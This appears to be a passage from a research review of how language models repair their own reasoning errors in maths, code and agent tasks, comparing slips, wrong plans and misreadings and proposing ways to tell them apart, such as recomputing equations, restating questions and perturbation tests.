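Their worked example of an arithmetic error is even less suitable. A store offers 20% off, then another 15% off the discounted price, and the question asks for the total discount. GPT-4 added the two percentages and answered 35%. The right answer is 32%, because the customer pays 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the original price. The loop classed this as an arithmetic error, but GPT-4 added correctly. Its mistake was a wrong plan, or perhaps a misreading of "the discounted price". GPT-4 corrected it in one round, after being told that the second discount applies to the already-discounted price. If the planted errors are mislabeled in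 a similar way, some of the repairs counted as arithmetic fixed non-local errors.

The instructions for each error type also differed in how specific they were, which may account for part of the 24-point gap. GPT-4 had to recompute a named step and show each operation for an arithmetic error, but for a false premise it had to re-examine the factual basis of a step, a much vaguer instruction.

The overall figures imply that the loop also turned about 12% of initially right answers into wrong ones. It repaired 68.7% of initially wrong answers, which alone would have raised accuracy from 58.4% to 87.0%. Accuracy reached only 79.8%, which is 7.2 points lower.

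### Arithmetic slips that survive a recheck

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that calculation errors were the hardest type for models to find and correct, the opposite of the ranking in *CyberCorrect*. It tested eleven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7B, on maths solutions containing known types of error. Telling the models which type to look for improved their average correction accuracy by 47.9%.

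The lowest repair rate for slips comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict when the model had made an arithmetic error. They added a follow-up prompt to the model's GSM8K solutions immediately after each step the probes flagged. The best of several prompts corrected only 11.8% of the flagged errors, even though these errors were about as local as errors can be and the prompt directly followed each one. The model kept almost all of the correct steps that the probes had flagged by mistake.

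*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models on errors planted in their own reasoning. Without being told to check, the models noticed and recovered from these errors more often than researchers had generally believed, but they also commonly missed simple ones. The experiment used low-level changes, such as corrupted arithmetic, and didn't compare them with changes to the whole approach.

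The wording of the recheck may matter as much as the kind of error. *Self-Correction Bench* compares how models handle the same error in a user's text and in their own. The average "blind spot" rate, which measures failures to correct errors in a model's own output, was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these blind spots by 89.3%. A repair rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's repair rate with another.

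### Repairing code

Errors in programs are easier to classify than errors in maths solutions in one respect, because Python reports how a program failed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) used these reports to compare repair rates for seven models from 2024 and 2025. The models wrote Python solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval and to 257 short tasks from another collection, MBPP. When a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its own code and the error message, and tried again, up to four times.

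On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, which occur when a program runs but gives the wrong output. Assertion errors were the most common kind for every model. On MBPP, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors, probably because the programs are shorter and faults are easier to find.

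An assertion error is a logical failure, but it doesn't always come from a misunderstanding. A program can give the wrong output because of a wrong index in one line, an unsuitable algorithm or a misreading of the task, and Python reports all three in the same way. A name error message identifies the undefined name, which nearly gives the location and the cause, while an assertion message may show little more than that the output was wrong. The gap between 77% and 45% could come from the kind of error, the message, or both.

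All of these repairs had outside help, because test results determined when the loop stopped. The repair rates are therefore closer to those of an oracle loop than to those of intrinsic self-correction.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | After two repair rounds | After four repair rounds | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 63.6% |
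| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 40.0% |

These are the HumanEval results. Across the two collections, the first two repair rounds produced between 76% and 95% of each model's total gain.

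Arimbur reports that more capable models repaired a larger share of their failures, the opposite of Li's paradox, but the table does not clearly support this. Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest model and repaired the least, but Qwen3 had the best first-attempt score and repaired the second least. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score was low partly because its reasoning text interfered with code extraction, so some of its repairs may have fixed the format of an answer rather than its logic. With 20 to 54 failures per model, neither Li's pattern nor its opposite is clear.

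Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts, giving four of the models five independent tries at each HumanEval problem and counting a problem as solved if any try passed. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems this way than with repair (79.9% against 76.8%). Qwen3 scored 92.7% with both methods, while repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Repair also used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. But the fresh attempts used a more random sampling setting, so the difference isn't due to the error messages alone. Where repair did better, its gain of two to four points was small next to the repair rates themselves, which suggests that the model could have written many of the repaired programs correctly on another try.

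Results varied between runs. Llama 3.1 8B failed one problem with assertion errors on its first three attempts, then solved it. It failed another with assertion errors on all five attempts. On a third problem, Scout produced a type error (an operation on the wrong kind of data), an assertion error, another type error, and then a working program. Arimbur takes this as evidence that the model was restructuring its approach and not only patching lines, which would mean that some loops repair wrong plans.

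The same order appears when models correct other people's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), models repaired syntax and type errors in students' programs better than logical errors. But the students' misunderstandings may differ from the models', and a model correcting a student doesn't have to overcome its own earlier reading of the task.

### Open-ended tasks and agents

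In maths and code, a repair counts if the final answer is right, whether or not the original fault was fixed. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models repeated the same kind of mistake. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to write four such questions per session without copying existing ones, and a question failed if any of three language models judging it found a fault.

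The models were then told which items had failed, and they explained the failures, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, so second attempts repaired about 27% of the failed items on average. Among the second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same category as before. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% repeat rate expected by chance, which is high because a few categories account for most failures.

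Repair also depended on the task. The models repaired about 13% of their failures when they had to invent items, and about 44% when they could look for existing trick questions outside the test and adapt them. Telling the models to replace the failed items, without any reflection, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Agreement between the judges and human raters was only moderate, which weakens these results.

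One run with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, shows how hard these failures are to classify. The model proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads doubling in area and wrongly claimed that it wasn't part of the test. After reflecting, it proposed the same puzzle with the same justification. It had correctly restated the rule against copying both times, so it hadn't obviously misread the task. It was wrong about a single fact, which would make this an execution error, but reflecting didn't correct it.

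Agents are models that carry out tasks by clicking, typing and using other software, so they see the effects of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs and recorded whether the agent recovered without outside help. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took at most two steps. In one web task, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The agent had a clear goal but clicked in the wrong place, so this was an execution error.

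Newer models recovered from more of their errors. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, recovered from 65.9%, compared with 45.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was about as large when counting only tasks where all three desktop models made errors. This is further evidence against a general rule that stronger models repair less, at least where the environment provides feedback.

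Duan and colleagues count misinterpreted instructions as errors along with wrong clicks and failed commands, but they don't give a separate recovery rate for each type. Within a run, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easier to recover from throughout a run, so recovering from one predicts recovering from the next. If so, recovery depends a good deal on the type of error, though we can't tell from these figures which types are easier.

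As with Haiku, repair didn't always require noticing the error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, Duan and colleagues found no point at which the agent recognised its mistake. For instance, an agent that kept switching between two product pages might then choose the right product.

### Newer models

No published study seems to report how often the leading models of 2026 repair each kind of reasoning error. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI in November. Their loop breaks a solution into claims, checks them in order with mathematical software, and has the model redo everything from the first claim that fails. Average accuracy on five sets of hard maths problems was 63.8%, against 50.3% for the best alternative they tried. These figures don't separate kinds of error, so the gain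 could come from better repair of slips, of wrong plans or of both.

Zou and colleagues' main example shows why the distinction would be worth recording. A problem asks for all real roots of an equation, and a solution gives 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation, so substituting them back reveals no error. But the solution had reached x² = 4 and dropped the root −2. Their loop catches this by adding a claim that all solutions to x² = 4 have been found. The omission could be a slip or a failure to grasp "all", depending on the rest of the trace, but the repair would count the same either way.

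*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) breaks down its results by type of step, but it measures grading rather than repair. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, marked steps in maths solutions as sound or unsound, and it was stricter than human experts. The researchers then told it how its marks differed from the experts' and had it grade new steps. The gap between the share of steps it marked sound and the experts' share fell from 14.6 to 3.6 points for computation steps, but only from 10.8 to 6.2 points for inferences. GPT-5-mini had mostly become more lenient, and its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The larger change for computation steps is therefore not evidence that loops repair calculations better than inferences.

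### How far do "reliably" and "rarely" hold?

The evidence doesn't show that loops reliably repair slips without outside help. The best rate for a reasoning task, GPT-4's 78.3% on planted arithmetic errors, still leaves more than one error in five. For flagged arithmetic steps, which involve the same kind of mistake, the rate was only 11.8%. *CyberCorrect* and results on code give some support to the weaker claim that loops repair slips more often than other errors. The 2024 test of eleven models suggests the opposite, so which errors are repaired more often may depend on the model, the prompt and the labels.

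Loops seem to repair errors of logic and planning more often than "rarely" suggests. GPT-4 repaired 65% of planted logic gaps, and models with access to test results repaired about 45% of programs that ran but gave wrong output. If Li's labels are right, Haiku repaired at least 38% of its non-calculation errors, although this took up to three rounds and the answers were already known to be wrong.

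Loops may well repair misreadings in the strict sense only rarely, but the rate is unknown because nobody has yet counted them separately. Li's "setup" category comes closest, but it has no repair rate of its own. The categories of false premises, assertion errors and invalid test items either mix misreadings with other faults or leave them out.

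## Why can a model check its work and still miss a misreading?

In the solution to Janet's question that arrived at $30, the model mistook daily egg counts for weekly ones. Someone who saw only the working would find nothing wrong with it, because the arithmetic is right, each line follows from the one before, and the result is an amount of money per day.

### Errors that leave no mark

A checker that doesn't know the right answer has to look for a conflict. It can find an arithmetic slip within the reasoning trace, because 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 is false whatever the question was. But if the model misreads the question and then reasons correctly from that misreading, the trace is consistent with itself and conflicts only with the question. To find that conflict, the checker must read the question correctly, which the model has already failed to do once.

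Some misreadings do leave clues. The weekly reading uses a 7 that appears nowhere in the question, and other misreadings leave a given number unused. These clues are weak, though, because many correct solutions also use the number of days in a week, and some questions include numbers that the solution doesn't need.

In October 2026 Hegde measured how far such clues go. LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and got 27.8% right at the first attempt. A program extracted the equations from each trace and tested them with algebra software. A detector then estimated the chance that the answer was wrong, using the wording of the trace and four signals:

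- the share of equations that are true
- how well the numbers in the trace match those in the question
- whether the trace ever computes the quantity asked for
- whether each step uses only given numbers or earlier results

The detector was trained on labelled traces, but it had no reference answers for the test questions, and no language model acted as judge.

The detector's AUROC was 0.741, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. At the threshold Hegde chose, the detector flagged 540 traces, of which 473 were wrong. That is 87.6% precision, but 72% of all the traces were wrong, and the detector missed about half of the wrong ones.

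The detector missed so many because 67.1% of the wrong traces contain no false equation. Hegde sorted 1,068 failures from the training questions by type. Wrong plans made up 23.8%, misreadings 23.7%, and calculation errors within a good plan only 12.7%. The rest were mostly missing steps, equations set up but never solved, and traces that broke off or never engaged with the question. On the test questions, the detector flagged 28% of misreadings and 12% of wrong plans, compared with 18.3% of correct traces. It therefore had a weak signal for misreadings, on average, and no usable signal for wrong plans. It flagged wrong plans less often than correct traces, but the difference is about 11 traces out of 180, so "no better than chance" is a safer description than "worse than chance".

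The failure types are less certain than the other figures. A set of rules assigned them based on the equations, the numbers in the question and the structure of the trace. Those rules define a wrong plan as having sound arithmetic, so a detector that relies on arithmetic was bound to do badly on that class. Since equations alone rarely reveal a misreading, the combined 47.5% share of wrong plans and misreadings is more reliable than the split between them.

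The detector also missed some available evidence. It gave the $82 solution a score of 0.581, below its threshold of 0.683, because all four equations are true and every number has a source. None of the four signals tests whether a number is plausible, so the impossible 41 leftover eggs didn't count against the solution. Hegde accepts that this limit comes from the evidence the detector extracts, and that it doesn't prove every check without a reference answer must fail.

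### Do stronger models leave more marks or fewer?

LLaMA-2-7B-chat is a very weak model by current standards. Hegde expects the argument to hold for any model, since it depends only on what a trace contains, but warns that the share of failures without a false equation may differ in other models. A stronger model could fail mostly through slips, which would make self-checking more useful.

The available evidence suggests that models are worse at catching errors in solutions written by stronger models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't simply reflect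 the stronger model failing on different problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by how errors appear in the solutions. Weak models contradict themselves, while strong models make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as the solvers got stronger. A missed case is as hard to see from the trace alone as a misreading, though the two are different errors.

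### The checker inherits the solver's reading

A language model checking its own answer can reread the question, which Hegde's detector could do only crudely. Rereading exposes a misreading only if the model interprets the question differently the second time. Zhou and colleagues noticed that models asked to judge a solution tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. The check is then partly a second attempt at the problem, and wording that misled the model once can mislead it again.

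The most direct evidence for this comes from images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the models were just lenient, the researchers also had each one judge the others' wrong answers, without saying who had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. These figures adjust for differences in how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

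The influence of the proposed answer doesn't fully explain why a model misses errors when it checks. When Jin and colleagues hid that answer and had the model solve the problem afresh, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases where the original was wrong. Repeating the check didn't help much either. After a five-round loop, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had been accepted, and no more than 5.9% had been corrected.

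Misjudging a scan differs from misreading a sentence, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones. The 79.0% should also be compared with the rate of repetition expected by chance, because sets of medical questions commonly include yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer to repeat.

A small count of errors on text problems fits the same account. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that self-checking cut the arithmetic errors of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from nine to four on one set of competition problems, while failures to understand the problem stayed at three on another set. These totals are for different problems, so they don't give a repair rate.

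### Models overlook errors in their own text

*Self-Correction Bench* measures a different cause, a blind spot for errors in the model's own output. In a simple case, the researcher asks what 1 + 1 is, then puts "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply can do the sum, so lack of knowledge can't be the cause.

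The blind spot rate compares how often a model still reaches the right answer in the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that recovers 80% of the time from a user's error but 20% of the time from its own has a blind spot of 75%. The open models averaged 64.5%, while two Anthropic models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" greatly reduced the open models' blind spots, which suggests that they could detect their errors but weren't checking for them.

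This mechanism isn't specific to misreadings. The models also missed planted arithmetic mistakes that were plainly visible, which helps explain why so many local slips survive a recheck. The likely fix also differs from the one for an inherited reading. Moving the model's answer into the user's message should remove the blind spot, whereas the models that Jin and colleagues tested still favoured their own errors when they judged their answers in new conversations. "Wait" may do little for a misreading, since the model would find nothing false when it reread the trace, but nobody seems to have tested this.

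The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and overstates how much the blind spot matters in ordinary use. *Self-Correction Bench* also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so they could have caught at least that share in their own text. They missed the other 90% or so whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge or misread the question both times. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, so it probably matters less for current systems than for the models of 2024.

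### Good feedback isn't always enough

Even if a checker finds the misreading, the solver still has to act on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this step under very favourable conditions in *Feedback Friction*. Whenever a solver answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and explained the error without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all earlier attempts and feedback in view. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models.

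Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the solvers could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that level. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. It attributed at most 31% of them to poor feedback and between 62.8% and 100% to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human labellers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The highest percentages come from few cases, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

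Jiang and colleagues' result is compatible with Madaan and colleagues' finding that only 6% of the failed Self-Refine runs they read came from misapplying good feedback. In Self-Refine, the model wrote its own feedback, which was usually bad, so it seldom had good feedback to misapply. Jiang and colleagues supplied good feedback throughout, which exposed the model's difficulty in applying it.

The experiments did not establish why solvers resist correction. Neither the solver's confidence, nor its likely familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

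Jiang and colleagues didn't sort errors into slips and misreadings, but results from two of their tasks hint at how feedback affects each. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, where most errors are presumably slips, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect with feedback. On a variant that required treating the digits as base 16, no model got above 20%. The variant required dropping a familiar procedure, which is closer to abandoning a wrong plan than to fixing a calculation. But it is also much harder, and the feedback on it was worse.

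### Checks that go back to the question

The argument from missing marks applies to checks that look only at the trace. Some checks return to the question, and they do better. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents one called ProCo, which hides one number from the question, inserts the proposed answer, and has the model solve for the hidden number. For Janet, the model would have to find X, given that her ducks lay X eggs a day and that she makes $18. If the model gets 16, the loop accepts $18. Otherwise the model answers the original question again, with a hint that the answer is probably not $18. The loop runs for at most three rounds and stops early if the model repeats its previous answer.

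| Accuracy on GSM8K | First answer | After asking the model to find mistakes | After ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6% | 75.1% | 87.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.4% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.6% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that solving backwards, as ProCo does, improves on the ordinary review mainly because the model discards fewer right answers. After three rounds, ProCo had changed 8.2% of GSM8K answers from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, compared with 7.6% and 9.1% for the review. These figures are only a rough guide, because if they are shares of all the questions, they imply a final accuracy of 84.3%, not the 87.1% in the table. Wu, Zeng and colleagues don't say which kinds of error ProCo repaired.

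Janet's question shows what the check can catch. With the right procedure, the model finds the number of eggs by halving the income and adding the seven Janet uses.

| Proposed answer | Error | X with the right procedure | X if the model repeats its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | None | 16, accepted | Does not apply |
| $16 | Slip: 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 | 15, rejected | 16, but only if it writes 8 + 7 = 16 |
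| $82 | Wrong plan: multiplies the eggs by 3 | 48, rejected | 16, accepted |
| $30 | Misreading: takes three and four eggs as weekly | 22, rejected | 16, accepted |

The slip rarely passes the check, because the model would have to make a second slip that exactly cancels the first. The wrong plan passes if the model undoes its own extra step, working from $82 to 41 eggs, then to 48, and dividing by 3. Nothing in the reworded question calls for that division, so the model may well leave it out and expose the error. The misreading is more likely to pass. A model that still takes the seven eggs as a weekly amount turns $30 a day into $210 a week and 105 eggs sold, adds seven to get 112, and divides by seven days to get 16, the original number.

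Let g be the procedure the model used to get its answer and h the procedure it reverses in the check, both as functions of the hidden number x. If each answer fits only one value of x, the answer passes the check exactly when h(x) = g(x). If h is the correct procedure, an answer that passes is right. If h and g are the same, the answer passes however wrong the procedure is. Solving backwards therefore tests whether two readings of the question agree. Hiding a number changes little of the wording, so the phrase that caused the misreading is usually still there. Hegde's perturbation test, which changes a number instead of hiding it, has the same weakness.

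The condition about x also matters. In Yoshida and colleagues' problem about a friend with at least 200 eggs, the right answer is 313. If the check hides the 200, any minimum from 158 to 313 gives the same answer, so the model cannot recover 200 and ProCo would probably reject a correct solution.

A repeated misreading is easier to expose by asking a question that the two readings answer differently, such as whether Janet eats three eggs a day or three a week. Jin and colleagues did something similar with medical images. When a fresh attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, they reduced the disagreement to one small visual detail and had the model report that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The method only works when the fresh attempt produces a different answer, and it usually produced the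 same one.

Yoshida and colleagues have the model check its reading of the question earlier, while it is still solving the problem. Their five checking questions include whether the model has extracted all the conditions in the text and whether it has added assumptions. To test whether the content of the questions mattered, they also tried just telling the model to pay particular attention, and asking it two general questions about logic and understanding. The table gives the average number of wrong answers over ten runs on 4,300 MATH problems.

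| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| "Pay particular attention" | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two general questions | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Five specific questions | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

The specific questions removed 36% of Qwen3's wrong answers but only 3% of Llama's and 2% of Gemma's. For Qwen3, the two general questions alone produced most of this reduction. Its results with the standard prompt also varied far more between runs than those of the other models, and the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer. Some of its improvement may therefore come from cleaner answer formatting rather than better reading.

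The egg collection shows how such a prompt can work. Telling Llama to pay attention didn't change its wrong answer of 157. With the five questions, it first wrote down the minimum of 200, later identified 157 as too small, and corrected its answer. Writing the minimum into the trace made the error detectable, because 157 conflicted with it. This helps with conditions that a model would otherwise skip or forget. It helps much less when the model misreads a condition, because the model writes its misreading into the list, and the steps that follow from "three eggs a week" will agree with it.

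## How can a slip be told from a misunderstanding?

An evaluator who wants separate repair rates for slips, wrong plans and misreadings has to sort a model's wrong answers first. Since a misreading may leave no mark in the trace, a workable procedure adds three tests to reading it:

1. Label the first error in each wrong trace, without knowing whether the loop later repaired it.
2. Check every equation by machine, correct the false ones and recompute what follows.
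3. Give the model a correct restatement of the question, with no hint about the solution.
4. Have the model answer the original question many times afresh, and see whether the same wrong answer keeps coming back.

Researchers have already labelled first errors, checked equations by machine and sampled repeated answers, though not always to tell slips from misunderstandings. The argument for using the restatement comes from the definition of a misreading. Each of the three wrong answers to Janet's egg question should produce a different pattern of test results.

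| Wrong answer | Recomputing | Correct restatement | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16, a slip | Gives $18 | Little change from fresh attempts | Mostly $18 |
| $82, a wrong plan | Changes nothing | Perhaps some improvement | $82 again if the model tends towards that plan |
| $30, a misreading | Changes nothing | Mostly $18 | $30 again if the wording misleads the model each time |

### Labelling the first error

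For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics mark the earliest error in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The experts ignored later errors, because a step that correctly uses a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong. At first they worked without reference solutions, but they hesitated whenever they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

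Even so, the experts often disagreed. Three of them marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 66.7% from GSM8K and 47.8% from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. For solutions without errors, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%.

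These labels give only the position of the error. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask for its type because they considered classifying errors by type intractable. They also found wrong steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a repair rate based on final answers will therefore count some traces as repaired when they still contain an error.

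### Recomputing the trace

Software can do most of the second step. Hegde's equation checker already marks each equation true or false, and an evaluator can then correct each false result and use the corrected value in later steps. If this produces the right answer, as it does in the $16 solution, the error is a slip. If the answer changes but is still wrong, the trace may also contain a misreading or a wrong plan.

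A trace with no false equations can still contain a slip, though. A true equation can include a miscopied number or a misremembered date, so someone still has to compare the numbers in the trace with the question and with known facts. Hegde's software can also raise false alarms. If a model writes "12 × 4 = 46" and corrects itself on the same line, the software still counts a false equation, and reasoning models often correct themselves this way. An early version also read "60-20" as two separate numbers and dropped the equation without warning, which affected 13 traces. Evaluators should check a sample of the extracted equations by hand.

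### Restating the question and asking again

If the model misread the question, a clearer version should help it more than another try at the original. For the Janet problem, the restatement could say that the ducks lay 16 eggs every day, that Janet eats three and bakes with four of them every day, and that she sells each remaining egg for $2. It shouldn't mention subtraction or the totals of seven and nine. The restatement should be written by someone who hasn't seen the wrong trace, since a writer who knows the model's mistake may steer the model away from it.

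One success with the restatement proves little, because the model might have succeeded on any second try. The evaluator needs to compare repeated attempts with the restatement against an equal number of fresh attempts at the original wording. If a model gets 17 of 20 right with the restatement and 2 of 20 without it, the wording was probably the problem. If it gets 17 right both ways, the first error was probably a chance slip. If it gets 2 right both ways, it may lack a workable plan or some knowledge. The test is less reliable at separating misreadings from wrong plans, because setting out the facts in order can also suggest which operations to use.

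Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer. Larger models made far fewer other errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The questions were on trivia and school science, so these results may not hold for mathematics.

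Requiring all 15 answers to match is strict. A model that makes the same mistake 95% of the time would meet that requirement in only 46% of cases (0.95¹⁵). Reporting the share of attempts that repeat the error avoids an arbitrary cut-off.

Whether an error repeats across attempts doesn't reliably show whether it is a local slip or a misreading. A model that has learned the wrong launch date for the Hubble telescope will repeat it every time, although correcting that one fact would fix the answer. A model might also misread a problem only some of the time, taking Janet's three eggs as daily in some attempts and weekly in others.

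For this reason, the results of fresh attempts shouldn't change the label from the first step. Reporting the label separately from how often the error recurs makes it possible to test whether the two are correlated.

### The perturbation test

Fresh attempts show whether the model's answer is stable. A perturbation test changes a number in the question and checks whether the model behaves as the procedure in its trace predicts. Hegde built a perturbation test that needs no reference answer and ran it on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's solutions to the GSM8K test questions.

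The software first turns the trace into a small program. It takes the left-hand side of each equation, replaces numbers from the question with variables, and replaces earlier results with references to the steps that produced them. The $82 solution becomes:

a = eggs × breakfast

b = a − breakfast

c = b − muffins

answer = price × c

Next, the software changes one number in the question and runs the program. When the price was raised from $2 to $5, the program gave 5 × 41 = $205. LLaMA answered the changed question once and got $450. Because the two answers differed, the test refuted the trace. Matching answers would have supported it. Doubling the eggs to 32 also refuted the trace, because the program gave $178 and LLaMA gave $72.

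A number is suitable only if the trace uses it, it appears only once in the question, and its new value doesn't match another number there. The changed question must still make sense (no fractions of an egg, for example), and the program's answer must change. Of the 1,319 questions, 937 (71.0%) met these conditions, and for 847 of those the software could also read an answer from LLaMA's original trace.

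| Verdict | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share of traces that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

Support is fairly strong evidence, since it nearly doubles the chance that a trace is right. Refutation is weaker evidence, since the test refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces but also 45.5% of the right ones. It refutes a sound trace whenever the model gets the changed question wrong, and LLaMA answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. In the egg example, the right answers were $45 and $50, so LLaMA's new answers were also wrong, and the refutations were due as much to its unreliability as to the flaw in the trace.

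The programs themselves were more dependable. In a separate check on 1,500 training traces, programs taken from correct traces gave the correct answer to the changed question 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for programs from incorrect traces. Hegde therefore expects fewer false refutations with a stronger model, but hasn't measured this.

The test finds many errors that leave no false equation. It refuted 157 of 185 misreadings and 140 of 180 wrong plans, or 81.4% of the two together. It refuted calculation errors at about the same rate (69 of 83, or 83%), so a refutation doesn't show which kind of error the model made.

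With a more reliable model, the verdicts might better separate slips from misunderstandings. The program recomputes every left-hand side, which removes an arithmetic slip, so the $16 solution becomes a correct program that predicts $45 at the higher price. A model that normally solves such questions would also answer $45, and the test would support the procedure even though the original answer was wrong. The $82 solution would still predict $205, and the test would refute its procedure.

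The test misses a misreading that the model repeats. If the price rises to $5, the program from the $30 solution gives (16 × 7 − 3 − 4) × 5 ÷ 7 = $75. A model that again takes the three and four eggs as weekly amounts will also answer $75, so the test will support the wrong trace. Of the 95 wrong traces that the test supported, 28 were misreadings and 40 were wrong plans. Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a larger share of their errors in trivia and science. If this is also true in mathematics, the test will miss more of larger models' errors.

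An evaluator with a reference solution can narrow this gap by running the program on the original numbers. The program from the $16 solution gives $18, while the program from the $30 solution still gives $30. The second step uses the same recomputation, so the perturbation test and the equation check work best together.

### Do people agree on the labels?

People agree well on whether an answer contains an error. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), three annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7% on a sample of 210 responses. Agreement tends to fall when people have to classify the error. For *AudioProcessBench*, two annotators agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on their type more than 85% of the time. Both of these agreement rates are inflated because they come from traces on which two language models had already agreed.

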